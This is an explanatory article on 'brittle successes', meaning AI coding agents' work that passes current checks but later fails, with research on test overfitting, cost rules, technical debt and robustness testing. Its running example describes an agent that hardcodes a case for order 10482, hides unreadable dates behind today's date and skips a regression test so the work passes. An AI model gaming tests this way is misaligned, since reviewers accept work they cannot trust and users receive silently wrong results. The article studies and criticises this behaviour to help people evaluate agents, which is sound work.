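# Brittle successes: judging whether an AI agent's finished work will last

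## What a brittle success is

A brittle success is work by an AI agent that passes its present checks but later fails under ordinary conditions in which people still expected it to work. Most examples come from software, where coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and test programs with little step-by-step direction) fix faults and add features that a person then accepts or rejects. That person judges the work when the agent finishes it, relying on checks run under current conditions, before the work has been exposed to new data, a different machine or further edits.

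Suppose a retailer has a program that reads the latest orders every night and emails the sales team a report of revenue by order date. One night the program stops halfway because it can read only dates written like 2026-03-14, and order 10482 came from a new reseller whose system writes them like 14.03.2026. A developer writes a test containing order 10482 and asks a coding agent to get the report working before the next run.

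The agent adds a line that gives order 10482 the date 14 March. It wraps the date-reading step in an error handler that replaces any other unreadable date with today's date. It also marks one slow test, which replays a full month of old orders, as skipped. Every remaining test passes, the report goes out that evening with the right figures, and the developer accepts the change.

Less than three weeks later the reseller sends an order dated 30.03.2026, which reaches the program on 2 April. The handler records the date as 2 April, so the sale appears in April instead of March, with no error message. A sound repair would have made the date reader accept the reseller's format and stop with a clear message at any date it still could not read.

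### The three conditions

Work is a brittle success if it passes the checks in place when someone accepts it, it later fails, and the circumstance that causes the failure is ordinary and within the requirement. The requirement is what the user asked for or plainly took for granted. The sales report meets all three conditions. The retailer had just taken on a reseller, so more orders in the same format were bound to come, and the requirement (revenue by order date) had not changed.

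Whether a circumstance was ordinary is a matter of judgement. If the report had stopped because the retailer moved all its orders to a different kind of database, few people would have blamed the repair. A second order from a known reseller is clearly ordinary. A library update is harder to classify, and whether it counts as ordinary depends on how long the user needs the work to last.

Two other kinds of failure can look similar. Some work is already wrong on today's inputs. If the agent's repair had counted order 10482 twice, the report would have been wrong that same evening, and anyone who compared it with the orders could have found the error at once. Other work fails only because the requirement changed. If the finance team decides in May to report revenue by shipping date, the old figures will no longer meet its needs, even though the repair had no defect. Pan, Zhang and colleagues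 (2026) had to make this distinction in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* to score agents over sequences of changes to the same code. They stopped using earlier tests of a behaviour once a later change by the human developers deliberately redefined it, so that they could attribute any other failure of an earlier test to the agent's code.

Whether work is brittle or already wrong can depend on who is using it. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of weak tests in a coding benchmark, describes a fault in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The repair had to convert a database password to text before handing it to another program. The original test tried only text passwords, so 25 wrong patches (proposed code changes) passed even though they left out the conversion. Such a patch works on a site whose passwords are all text until someone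 configures a different kind, but it is broken from the first day on a site that already stores its password as a number.

Brittleness also overlaps with technical debt, the future cost of having finished sooner, which can slow the next change without ever causing a failure.

### Five common forms

Most brittle successes in software take one of five forms, and a single change can contain several, as the sales-report repair does.

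- A hardcoded special case returns the expected answer for particular known inputs instead of computing it, like the line for order 10482.
- A suppressed error is a failure that the code catches and hides, often by returning a default value such as today's date.
- A disabled check is a test, warning or validation step that the agent skipped, deleted or loosened so that the work would pass.
- A temporary workaround removes a symptom and leaves its cause in place, such as a nightly restart for a program that slowly runs out of memory.
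- An undocumented configuration change is a setting that the agent altered on one machine and left out of the delivered work, which then fails on any other machine.

Researchers have found brittle successes in code repairs by language models. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) uses the term "test-specific heuristic overfitting" for patches that pass all the developers' tests by adding a narrow rule fitted to the one observed failure. Its example is a patch by Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a routine that copies data. The added rule may avoid the failure exposed by the call `createCopy(0, -1)`, but it does not implement the copying behaviour the developers intended. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, lists patches that suppress symptoms without meeting the specification among the persistent risks of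 automated repair.

### Tests, continuous integration, dependencies and verifiers

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's collection of tests is called its test suite. Continuous integration is a service that rebuilds the program and runs the suite whenever someone proposes a change, and many teams merge a change only after that run succeeds. A dependency is outside code that a program relies on, such as a library for reading dates. Its maintainers release new versions on their own schedule, so a program's behaviour can change even when nobody on the team has edited it.

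A verifier is the program that determines whether an agent's output earns credit in a benchmark or reward in training. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent the code of an open-source project and a description of a real issue in it. Its verifier then runs tests the agent did not see while working.

Benchmarks of this family use two kinds of test, which Pan and colleagues define by their results on the code before and after the developers' own patch. A fail-to-pass test must fail on the old code and pass on the new, so it checks the behaviour that someone asked for. A pass-to-pass test must pass on both, so it detects regression, the loss of behaviour that used to work. In the sales report, the test containing order 10482 is fail-to-pass. The replay of a month of old orders was pass-to-pass, and after the agent skipped it, no remaining test could show whether a later edit had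 damaged the handling of those orders.

Neither sort of test can replace the other. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) showed two language models the normally hidden tests for each issue and let them revise their code until those tests passed. Of the 223 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed, 13 failed tests of existing behaviour, as did 22 of the 194 by GPT-4o. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a fail-to-pass test may cover only one example of the intended behaviour. It may also depend on an incidental detail of the developers' solution and so reject a different solution that is equally good.

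### Why passing checks leave behaviour open

A test suite checks a program's behaviour only on the inputs it includes, so many different programs can pass the same suite. For example, a version of the sales report with a proper date reader and the version with a special line for order 10482 give the same answer for that order, so both pass a test of it.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a 2015 study of program repair tools by Smith, Barr and colleagues, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. GenProg, an early automatic repair tool, received six tests and a student's faulty function for finding the median of three integers. With different random seeds, it produced two different patches that passed all six tests. Given the numbers 6, 2 and 8, the first patched function correctly returns 6, but the second returns 8. The second patch also failed two of the seven tests that the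 course instructor had written from the specification, while the student's original had failed only one. The six tests covered six of the about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations of three 32-bit integers.

According to Wu and colleagues, how much a pass is worth depends on which behaviours the test suite covers, whether its expected outcomes are right, and the environment in which it runs. Coverage is hard to judge. *SWE-ABS* distinguishes tests that never reach the code a patch affects from tests that reach it but accept an answer that is right only on the surface. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django in which the tests checked only the immediate output of a function that escapes special characters in text. No test followed that text into the code that later processes web addresses, so a patch passed despite fixing only the visible symptom and omitting the changes needed in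 that code.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting (passing the available tests without doing the intended job) can't be eliminated without a full specification, because tests alone are only a partial guide to correctness. Testers can still reduce it. When Smith and colleagues gave repair tools larger shares of a test suite, the resulting patches passed more of a second suite that the tools had never used, although the relationship was not strong.

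### The history in automated program repair

Researchers met the problem in automated program repair well before coding agents existed. In one prominent approach, "generate and validate", a tool starts with a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It tries many small edits and keeps an edit if all the tests then pass. By 2012 GenProg's developers had reported that the tool repaired 55 of 105 faults in real C programs.

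In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the patches. They called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite, then checked by hand whether each plausible patch had removed the fault. They did the same for patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to a deletion | Correct |
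|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered two of the 105 faults. Most of its reported patches failed the tests meant to validate them and were accepted because the test scripts were faulty. Many of the scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code. Nearly all the patches that did pass amounted to removing part of the program. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature and no test required it to work, so deleting the feature was enough to pass. One of these patches left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from an image library, which reopened a vulnerability that let attackers run code.

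Deletion is sometimes the right repair. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) notes that the correct patches from these tools were also deletions, but the tests could not separate the few good deletions from the many bad ones. Qi and colleagues illustrated this by building Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the faults, compared with GenProg's 18. They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch and ran GenProg again. It found new patches for two faults, both wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it found none.

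Some of these patches were brittle in the sense used here. They deleted the code that sets a variable's initial value, so the program read whatever was already in memory. That leftover value might let the tests pass on the test machine but could make the program fail in a different environment. Qi and colleagues called such patches "fragile".

Smith and colleagues measured the gap with held-out tests, which check the stated requirement but are hidden from the tool during the repair. They used 778 faulty student programs, each with one test suite for the tool and an independent second suite for judging the result. The median GenProg patch passed all of the first suite and 75% of the second. The instructor's versions of the assignments were only 13 to 24 lines long, so this result is weak evidence about large systems.

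Ahmed and colleagues studied the same question for language models and real projects. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed tests generated from the issue description, 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests; GPT-4o's rate was 33.0%. When Claude's first attempt failed the generated tests and it could revise, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. Both models have since been superseded. The failures also include work that was wrong from the start, and perhaps some sound patches that a narrow hidden test rejected. Still, the figures show that the problem is not limited to the older tools in which researchers first found it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) therefore takes its terms for agents' patches from the older repair literature.

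### Why intent is not part of the definition

GenProg scored each candidate edit by the tests it passed and had no intent to deceive, yet it removed working features. People do similar things in good faith. In the study by Smith and colleagues, students could see how many tests their programs passed but not the tests themselves, and they had been taught to start from the requirements. Their fixes also overfitted to the tests, and neither repair tool did significantly better. Qi and colleagues remark that human developers often get around difficult memory faults by removing the code that frees memory, which the repair tools also did.

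A coding agent could have made the three edits to the sales report out of carelessness, because the developer hurriedly told it to have the report working by evening, or because its training had rewarded passing tests by any means. The files look the same in each case. A reviewer can see from them that one line was written just for order 10482, and can work out what will happen to the reseller's next order, without knowing why the agent wrote it that way.

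## Deciding how long the work must last and what failure would cost

Before testing an agent's work, the person who will accept it should decide how long it has to keep working and how much trouble a failure would cause. A library update next spring could break a payment system, but it won't affect a script that will run once this afternoon. These answers also limit how much testing is worth doing, since a script that would take ten minutes to repair isn't worth a day of testing.

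The appearance of finished work helps little with this decision. The programmer Simon Willison writes that in half an hour he can now produce a project with a hundred saved changes, a polished description and tests for every line. It looks identical to a project made with great care, and he can't tell the two apart even in his own work. He trusts a project more if someone has used it every day for two weeks.

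Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, recommends setting a reliability target for each service and treating it as both a minimum and a maximum. An improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, and it takes engineers away from features that users would notice. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because fast development mattered more there. In the chapter's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising the share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99% is then worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that.

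### A cost rule for a single repair

The same comparison works for one repair. A durable fix is worth its extra cost when

extra cost < (chance of failure per month) × (cost of a failure) × (months in use).

Suppose a workaround takes 1 hour and a durable fix takes 8, which is 7 hours more. The workaround has a 5% chance of failing in any month. If you lose 20 hours to each failure, you lose an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 hour a month with the workaround, and the durable fix makes up the extra 7 hours after 7 months. If you lose 400 hours to each failure, the average is 20 hours a month and the durable fix makes up the extra time in about 10 days.

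This version assumes that the durable fix never fails and that someone restores the workaround after each failure. If the durable fix might fail too, the calculation should use the difference between the two options' chances of failure. If the team instead replaces the workaround for good after its first failure, the workaround can fail only once. The durable fix then breaks even during the ninth month, provided the 20 hours include that replacement.

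The sales report had a nearly 100% chance of failing within a month, so the proper date reader was worth building if the extra work would take less time than correcting one wrong report.

Sometimes the durable fix takes no more work than the workaround. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes adding a feature to CCMenu, a Mac program that shows the status of software builds. The agent had written functions that required an access token (a password-like string), although the token was supposed to be optional. When this caused an error, Doernenburg pasted the message back to the agent, which passed an empty string wherever the token was missing. The program then worked, but an empty string had become a second way to express "no token", and every call to the function needed the same addition. The proper repair was to add a single question mark to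 the function's declaration. Doernenburg calls this an anecdote, and the agent used an older model, Sonnet 3.5. It still suggests asking what the durable fix would involve before assuming that it takes more work.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to harm that nobody can undo. Estimating a failure at 400 hours assumes that 400 hours of work would repair the damage. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the other, a user's private contacts appear to somebody else, and Google considers it appropriate to shut the whole service down while engineers investigate. For a failure like the second, it is better to set a limit on the acceptable chance than to weigh it against hours saved.

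The rule also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A developer who saves seven hours with a workaround in a payment system may leave customers with double charges. The customers' losses belong in the cost of a failure even if the company never has to pay for them.

Silent failures distort the estimates of how much a failure would cost and how often failures happen. The cost keeps growing until somebody notices the failure. If the retailer used the sales report's wrong April figures to decide how much stock to buy, the cost would include the unsold goods. A team that doesn't notice failures will also think they are rare.

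Even for visible failures, the monthly chance is usually a guess, because it depends on which conditions are likely to change and how much weight each deserves. In the 20-hour example, a true chance of 1% would move the break-even point from 7 months to 35, and a chance of 20% would move it to less than 2. The rule is most useful when the answer stays the same across the plausible range. With a 400-hour failure, for example, the durable fix breaks even within two months even if the monthly chance is only 1%.

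### Technical debt and its critics

Even a workaround that never fails can slow later work by adding technical debt. Cunningham (1992) introduced the debt comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building investment software. Immature code may work well and satisfy the customer, he observed, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. A little debt speeds up development, he wrote, "so long as it is paid back promptly with a rewrite". Time spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. His own team had rewritten the mature parts of its product many times, so his case for shipping early depended on a habit of rewriting code later.

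Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, illustrates the idea with numbers in *Technical Debt* (2019). A new feature would take six days in the present code but four in well-organised code, and reorganising the code would take five. Reorganising first therefore takes longer for one feature (nine days against six) but slightly less time for three similar features (17 days against 18). Because people estimate such figures poorly, Fowler recommends cleaning up a little with each change.

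He also notes that this interest, unlike interest on a loan, falls due only when someone has to work on the code, so a badly written part that nobody edits can stay as it is. That advice doesn't apply to brittle work, which can fail without anyone touching it, as the sales report did when a new order arrived. Where people do edit the code, the extra time their edits take belongs on the right-hand side of the cost rule. If the workaround in the example adds half an hour to each of two edits a month, that is another hour a month, and the durable fix breaks even after three and a half months instead of seven.

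Robert Martin, a programmer who writes as Uncle Bob, argued that a mess made through ignorance is not technical debt, because nobody decided to take it on. Fowler replied in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009) that the debt metaphor is helpful whether or not the team chose the mess. He separated deliberate debt from inadvertent debt, and prudent from reckless. Debt is deliberate and prudent when a team knowingly accepts a weak design to meet a release date after weighing the extra work it will cause later, and inadvertent and reckless when the team doesn't know its design is poor. Martin agreed with almost all of this in *We must ship now and deal with consequences* (2009), but thought inadvertent, reckless debt was the most common kind. According to InfoQ's *dissecting technical debt* (2009), he also held that a team that takes on debt deliberately has to keep its code especially clean, or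 it will struggle to repay the debt.

Someone who accepts an agent's workaround without recognising it takes on technical debt inadvertently, even if the workaround is clearly visible in the code. They can't weigh the consequences unless they find the workaround in the change or the agent discloses it.

Teams use the comparison with debt to justify neglecting quality when a feature is urgent, but Fowler thinks poor code starts to slow them down within weeks, so they may deliver later than if they had done the work properly.

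### How long temporary code stays

It is easy to underestimate the months in use, because temporary code often stays in use longer than planned. *Big Ball of Mud*, an essay by Foote and Yoder on how programs lose their structure, compares such code to a temporary shed that may stay up because it is useful and the money to replace it never arrives. A client who likes a prototype may decide to release it instead of paying for the next phase.

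Their first example is a conference registration system that began in 1995 as an experiment assembled from borrowed code. It grew to run on four machines across two continents, and its code was still essentially the same when they wrote about it. One of its scripts would have become unusably slow with more than about a hundred registrations. This didn't matter because the venue couldn't hold hundreds of people, but such limits usually go unrecorded, and someone who reused the script for a larger event would have had no warning. Their other example is the first wiki, a website that any visitor could edit. Cunningham, who had urged programmers to rewrite hasty code promptly, built it as a quick experiment and later polished it, but kept the original core.

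Better evidence comes from comments in which programmers admit that code needs more work, often marked "TODO" or "FIXME". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) traced such comments in nine scientific projects. On average, developers removed only 37.8% of them, with rates ranging from 15.0% to 58.6% across projects. For the comments they did remove, the median time to removal averaged 279 days across the projects. Earlier studies of other open-source software, which the paper reviews, found removal rates of about 40% to 90% and project medians of 18 to 173 days.

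*Evidence is All We Need* (2024), which tracked admitted debt in individual functions, also found wide differences between projects. The median time to removal was under 10 days in about a tenth of projects and over 100 days in 40%. All these times understate how long a typical comment stays, because they leave out comments that nobody has removed. The comments are also an imperfect record of temporary code, because a programmer can delete a comment without fixing the problem, and many shortcuts never get one. For AI-written code, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead checks whether each problem that a change introduced remains in the project's latest version.

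On this evidence, someone applying the cost rule to a workaround with no removal date should allow for a year or more of use, even if they plan to replace it next week.

### The case for a deliberate temporary fix

A temporary fix can be the right choice when waiting for a durable one is dangerous. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for faults that let a program read or write outside the memory reserved for some data. Attackers can use such faults to run their own code. Automated testing finds them faster than developers can repair them. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 1,500 unfixed reports.

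CodeMechanic starts from an input that makes the program crash. A language model identifies the pointer (the memory address the program was about to use) and the start and end of the block it should have stayed within. The system checks these answers against data from a debugger and a memory-error detector. It then inserts a guard just before the dangerous access, which stops the program if

pointer < start of block, or pointer + size of the access > end of block.

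Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a mitigation, not a permanent repair. It turns a possible break-in into a crash, which gives developers time to find the cause. This makes sense only where stopping is safer than carrying on. Someone also has to notice that the program has stopped. The guards printed in the paper end the program with exit code 0, which by convention means success, so a monitor that checks only exit codes would miss these stops.

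The researchers tested the system on 101 real faults, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and allowing up to five attempts each. They compared it with two agents that may edit any part of the code. They counted a patch as plausible if the original input no longer triggered the error, then inspected every plausible patch by hand. They called a patch acceptable if it blocked the reported fault without breaking intended functions, although some of these patches could silently mishandle malformed input.

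| System | Plausible | Acceptable | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

CodeMechanic produced the most acceptable patches, but a third of its plausible ones were still wrong, almost the same share as PatchAgent's. Restricting the agent to a small guard therefore made its plausible patches little more trustworthy than PatchAgent's, though it did make their effects easier to predict. Some of the faulty guards set the limits too tightly and stopped the program on valid input. Others were brittle successes because they contained a memory address copied from the one observed crash, so they could pass the replay and still leave the fault open to attack on the next run. Zheng and colleagues advise that a person review any guard containing such constants.

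### Conditions for accepting a temporary fix

*What is technical debt* (2015), by the US government software team 18F, argues that teams shouldn't aim for a product free of debt, but that a team that keeps an experimental feature must then finish it. A brittle result is acceptable on similar terms. Suppose the retailer needs its sales report tonight and nobody can build a proper date reader before Monday. A reasonable stopgap would leave out any order with an unreadable date and list those orders at the top of the report. The stopgap should meet five conditions.

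- It is disclosed. The sales team can see which orders are missing, and the person accepting the change knows why. PMI, a professional body for project managers, advises teams to accept debt explicitly, with the person responsible for the design leading the decision and the product's owner confirming it.
- Its effect is limited. The stopgap omits a few orders and leaves the stored data alone. Foote and Yoder recommend keeping quick code in its own module, where it can do less damage to the rest.
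- It is reversible. In a post on lowering the stakes of AI-written code, the blogger ezyang (2026) suggests separating experimental features from stable ones and letting users return to an earlier version if an update breaks something.
- Somebody owns it. A named developer receives the alert when the list of missing orders grows. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay on AI coding tools, argues that developers act more responsibly when they are on call for what they build.
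- It has a removal date. The developer sets the date when accepting the stopgap and adds a test that starts to fail once that date has passed, because a comment alone is easy to ignore.

The agent's actual repair failed every condition except perhaps reversibility. The old code could be restored, but that would not have corrected the wrong dates in reports that had already gone out.

### How developers record AI-related debt

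Developers sometimes disclose doubts about AI-written code. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments written between November 2022 and July 2025 that mention AI tools. Of 6,540 distinct comments, 96 also contained a marker such as "TODO" or "FIXME". Two people read those 96 and discarded 15 that did not involve both AI use and technical debt, leaving 81.

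Design problems accounted for 33 of the 81, unfinished features for 17, missing or inadequate tests for 17, defects for 11 and documentation for 3. Test problems made up 21% of the total, compared with 2% in an earlier study of admitted debt in general. Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that developers are using AI to produce a first version and putting off the checking, though they call the finding exploratory because the sample is small.

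In 34 comments, the developer was unsure whether the AI's work was correct or complete. One wrote that a set of validators "works but doesn't mean it works all the time", which is the concern with brittle successes. Another had kept a text-matching pattern suggested by Copilot, a coding assistant, despite having "no clue" what it was doing. In most of the comments quoted in the paper, the developer discloses a problem but doesn't say who will deal with it or by when, so these comments meet the first condition for a temporary fix but not the last two.

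The 81 comments can't show how common such debt is, because the search missed comments with different wording and debt that nobody admitted or noticed.

### Matching the tests to the task

A team can choose which tests to run based on how long the work must last and how much harm a failure would do. The four tasks below are typical cases, and the team should move a task to a stricter row if its failures would be silent or hard to undo.

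| Task | Required life and cost of failure | Tests needed before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One-off script that tidies a file | One run; minutes to redo if the original is safe | Run it on a copy of the real file and compare several results by hand |
| Nightly sales report | Months or years; wrong figures may go unnoticed | Try unseen orders from every source, including unreadable dates; run it on a fresh machine; confirm that errors reach a person |
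| Temporary guard against a known vulnerability | Days or weeks; a bad guard blocks valid use or leaves the fault open | Replay the crash with varied inputs and memory addresses; run normal workloads; confirm that staff see each stop and can remove the guard |
| Payment system | Years; customers may lose money | Try unseen, repeated and interrupted payments; rebuild on a fresh machine; update the libraries; make a further change and rerun all tests; rehearse a return to the old version |

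## Choosing the future conditions to test against

Once a team knows how long a piece of work must last, it has to decide which changes to test for. It can't test for them all, because every program fails under some change. Even a sound version of the sales report would stop if somebody unplugged the server. Calling a program robust therefore means little until somebody lists the changes it must survive. Reliability engineers make that list part of their definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions.

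A perturbation is a change to the inputs, the environment, the time or the surrounding code that leaves the requirement the same. A perturbation set lists the perturbations that a piece of work must survive, with a weight for each.

### Which conditions belong on the list

A condition should pass three tests before anyone uses it to reject work.

- The requirement still applies. A switch to reporting by shipping date doesn't belong on the list, because it changes what the report is for.
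- The change is likely within the planned life of the work. Where a failure would do great harm, a smaller likelihood is enough.
- A competent solution could survive it. The date 05/04/2026 means 5 April in London and 4 May in New York, and no program can tell which if the order doesn't show where it came from. A fair test would require the report to flag that order, and would not require it to guess the right date.

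The third test is easy to get wrong, so it helps to run each condition on a solution that an experienced developer trusts. If that solution fails, the condition probably needs correcting. Rabanser and colleagues had to deal with faulty tests in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose markedly, so some of the apparent failures had come from errors in the tasks.

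### Where to find candidates

Past incidents are the best place to start, because nobody can dismiss a failure that has already happened as far-fetched. The sales report stopped when a new reseller joined, so adding another reseller is an obvious test. The repository's change history shows which code people edit most often, and so where the next edit will probably be. Library maintainers often publish release schedules and end-of-support dates. The calendar supplies month ends, leap days, clock changes and the December rush. Logs of real inputs contain blank fields, repeated orders and strange characters that a tester might never think of.

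These records miss anything that hasn't happened yet. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide from a course on software reliability, suggests listing everything that can start an operation, including users, external systems and the system itself. For the sales report, that means the staff who rerun it by hand, the reseller's order system and the nightly timer. The tester can then ask what each might do differently next month. The timer, for example, might start a second run before the first has finished.

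### Operational profiles

The list needs weights, because some conditions are far more common than others. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed guiding tests by an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. In an example from Musa's 1999 slides, answered voice calls to subscribers without pagers make up 18% of a telephone service's use, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. A team with 1,000 tests would run 180 on the first of these operations. If it had to stop early, it would still have tested the most common operations most.

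A profile can cover machines as well as inputs. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile because customers' habits varied too widely to reproduce in full. This reduced the variation to a set of test environments that a commercial team could build. For the sales report, the configuration profile would cover the operating system and library versions, and the usage profile would cover the mix of orders.

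Rabanser and colleagues argue that this method doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so its possible tasks have no fixed frequencies. Finished work is usually easier to describe. For example, the sales report reads orders from known sources, and last year's orders show how common each type is. The profile still has to include expected changes, such as orders from the new reseller, which don't appear in last year's data.

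Criticality matters as well as frequency. *Software Reliability Engineering*, an RIT lecture, points out that defects matter more in heavily used or critical parts of a program. A tax report that runs once a year may still deserve many tests because it is critical.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who changes an input needs to know what the program should now do, which can be hard to work out. Checking a monthly total, for example, might mean adding up all the orders by hand for every test. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) showed how to test without knowing the right answer, by using a relation that must hold between the answers to related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines this metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function over several inputs and their outputs. The original input is the source test case, and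 the altered one is the follow-up test case.

Take a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network of two-way roads. On a large network, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points and compare. If the distances differ, at least one is wrong. Similarly, reordering a set of linear equations must not change their solution.

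Chen and colleagues started from tests the program had already passed, which testers usually set aside. They assumed the program was still faulty and built new tests to expose likely errors. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. Because of a bug, it skips the number just after the midpoint whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 at position 6 but fails to find the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40.

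The sales report has several relations of this type. Shuffling the orders should not change the report. Giving order 10482 a different number should not change the revenue figures either, but it would stop the agent's special case from working. Adding a €100 order dated 20 March should raise that day's revenue by €100 and leave every other day's revenue unchanged.

Satisfying a relation doesn't prove the answers are right. A route finder that always returned zero would give the same distance in both directions. A report that left out every reseller order would also come out the same if the orders were shuffled. A tester therefore needs several relations and at least a few answers worked out independently.

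### Three measures of robustness

A tester can summarise the results in different ways. Suppose the conditions have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, and the work passes a share p₁ to pₙ of the tests under each. If p₀ is the pass rate under unchanged conditions, then

weighted robustness = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

worst case = the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

drop = p₀ − weighted robustness.

The example below compares three repairs to the sales report. The agent's repair keeps its special line for order 10482 and substitutes today's date for any other date it can't read. The second repair, a "month-first reader", accepts dates with dots but tries the American order first, so it reads 03.04.2026 as 4 March. It reads 14.03.2026 correctly because there is no fourteenth month, so it passes the developer's test. The third repair reads dates correctly but uses a library that is installed on the current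 machine and missing from the delivered instructions.

The weights and pass rates are invented, except for the 64% pass rate. Each weight is the chance that the next change to affect the report will be of that type. The month-first reader gets 132 days of a 365-day year wrong, so it passes on 64% of order dates if orders are spread evenly over the year.

| Condition | Invented weight | Agent's repair | Month-first reader | Reader with missing library |
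|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reseller orders that arrive a few days late | 0.50 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| An unreadable date, which should stop the report with a clear message | 0.15 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Several times the usual number of orders in December | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A fresh machine | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| An update to an existing library | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Weighted robustness** | | **35%** | **82%** | **90%** |
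| **Worst case** | | **0%** | **64%** | **0%** |
| **Drop from 100%** | | **65 points** | **18 points** | **10 points** |

Weighted robustness suits work whose failures are tolerable and similarly serious, provided that the team has some basis for the weights. In this example, it estimates the chance that the report survives the next change, and it ranks the reader with the missing library higher. The worst-case measure, which ranks the month-first reader higher, is better when a failure under any listed condition would be unacceptable, as in a payment system, or when the weights are little more than guesses.

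Judging by the worst case works poorly for the sales report because it treats all failures alike. On a fresh machine, the reader with the missing library stops at once with an error that somebody can fix. The month-first reader silently puts orders under the wrong dates. Suppose a silent error loses 20 hours and a visible stop loses one (these figures are also invented). The next change would then lose an average of 0.50 × 0.36 × 20 = 3.6 hours with the month-first reader and 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 hours with the reader with the missing library. When failures differ this much, the team should compare the average time lost before choosing a repair by its pass rate.

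The drop adds nothing when the team is judging one accepted change, since accepted work starts at or near 100%. It is useful for comparing agents over many tasks, because it distinguishes work that broke when conditions changed from work that was already wrong. Rabanser and colleagues instead use a ratio, dividing accuracy under perturbation by ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 20% to 18% both score 0.9, even though the second fails most tasks. Teams should report the starting pass rate with either measure.

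Averages over many tasks can also hide how often a single task fails. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, gives a stricter measure that counts a task as a success only if it passes under every perturbation. If two tasks are tested under the same two perturbations and each fails under a different one, the pass rate is 50% both overall and under each perturbation, but the stricter measure gives 0%.

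### What 20 clean runs show

A pass rate from a few tests is only an estimate. Suppose a team draws 20 reseller orders at random and the report handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is (1 − f)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. A report that failed on one order in eight could still have passed all 20. It takes 59 clean runs to lower the bound to 5% and 299 to lower it to 1%.

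The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester draws them from the conditions the program will meet. In *INF4290 SRE*, a lecture on software reliability, Briand (2010) therefore has testers select cases at random according to the usage model. Running the report 20 times on the same order would usually reveal no more than running it once. The bound also doesn't apply to conditions outside the sample, so 20 clean runs on reseller orders provide no evidence about how the report will run on a fresh machine.

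Random sampling is good for estimating a failure rate, but a well-chosen case reveals a suspected fault faster. Three random dates would miss the fault in the month-first reader about a quarter of the time, while 03.04.2026 alone would reveal it every time.

### Two studies of agents under disturbance

Two studies have applied perturbation sets to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

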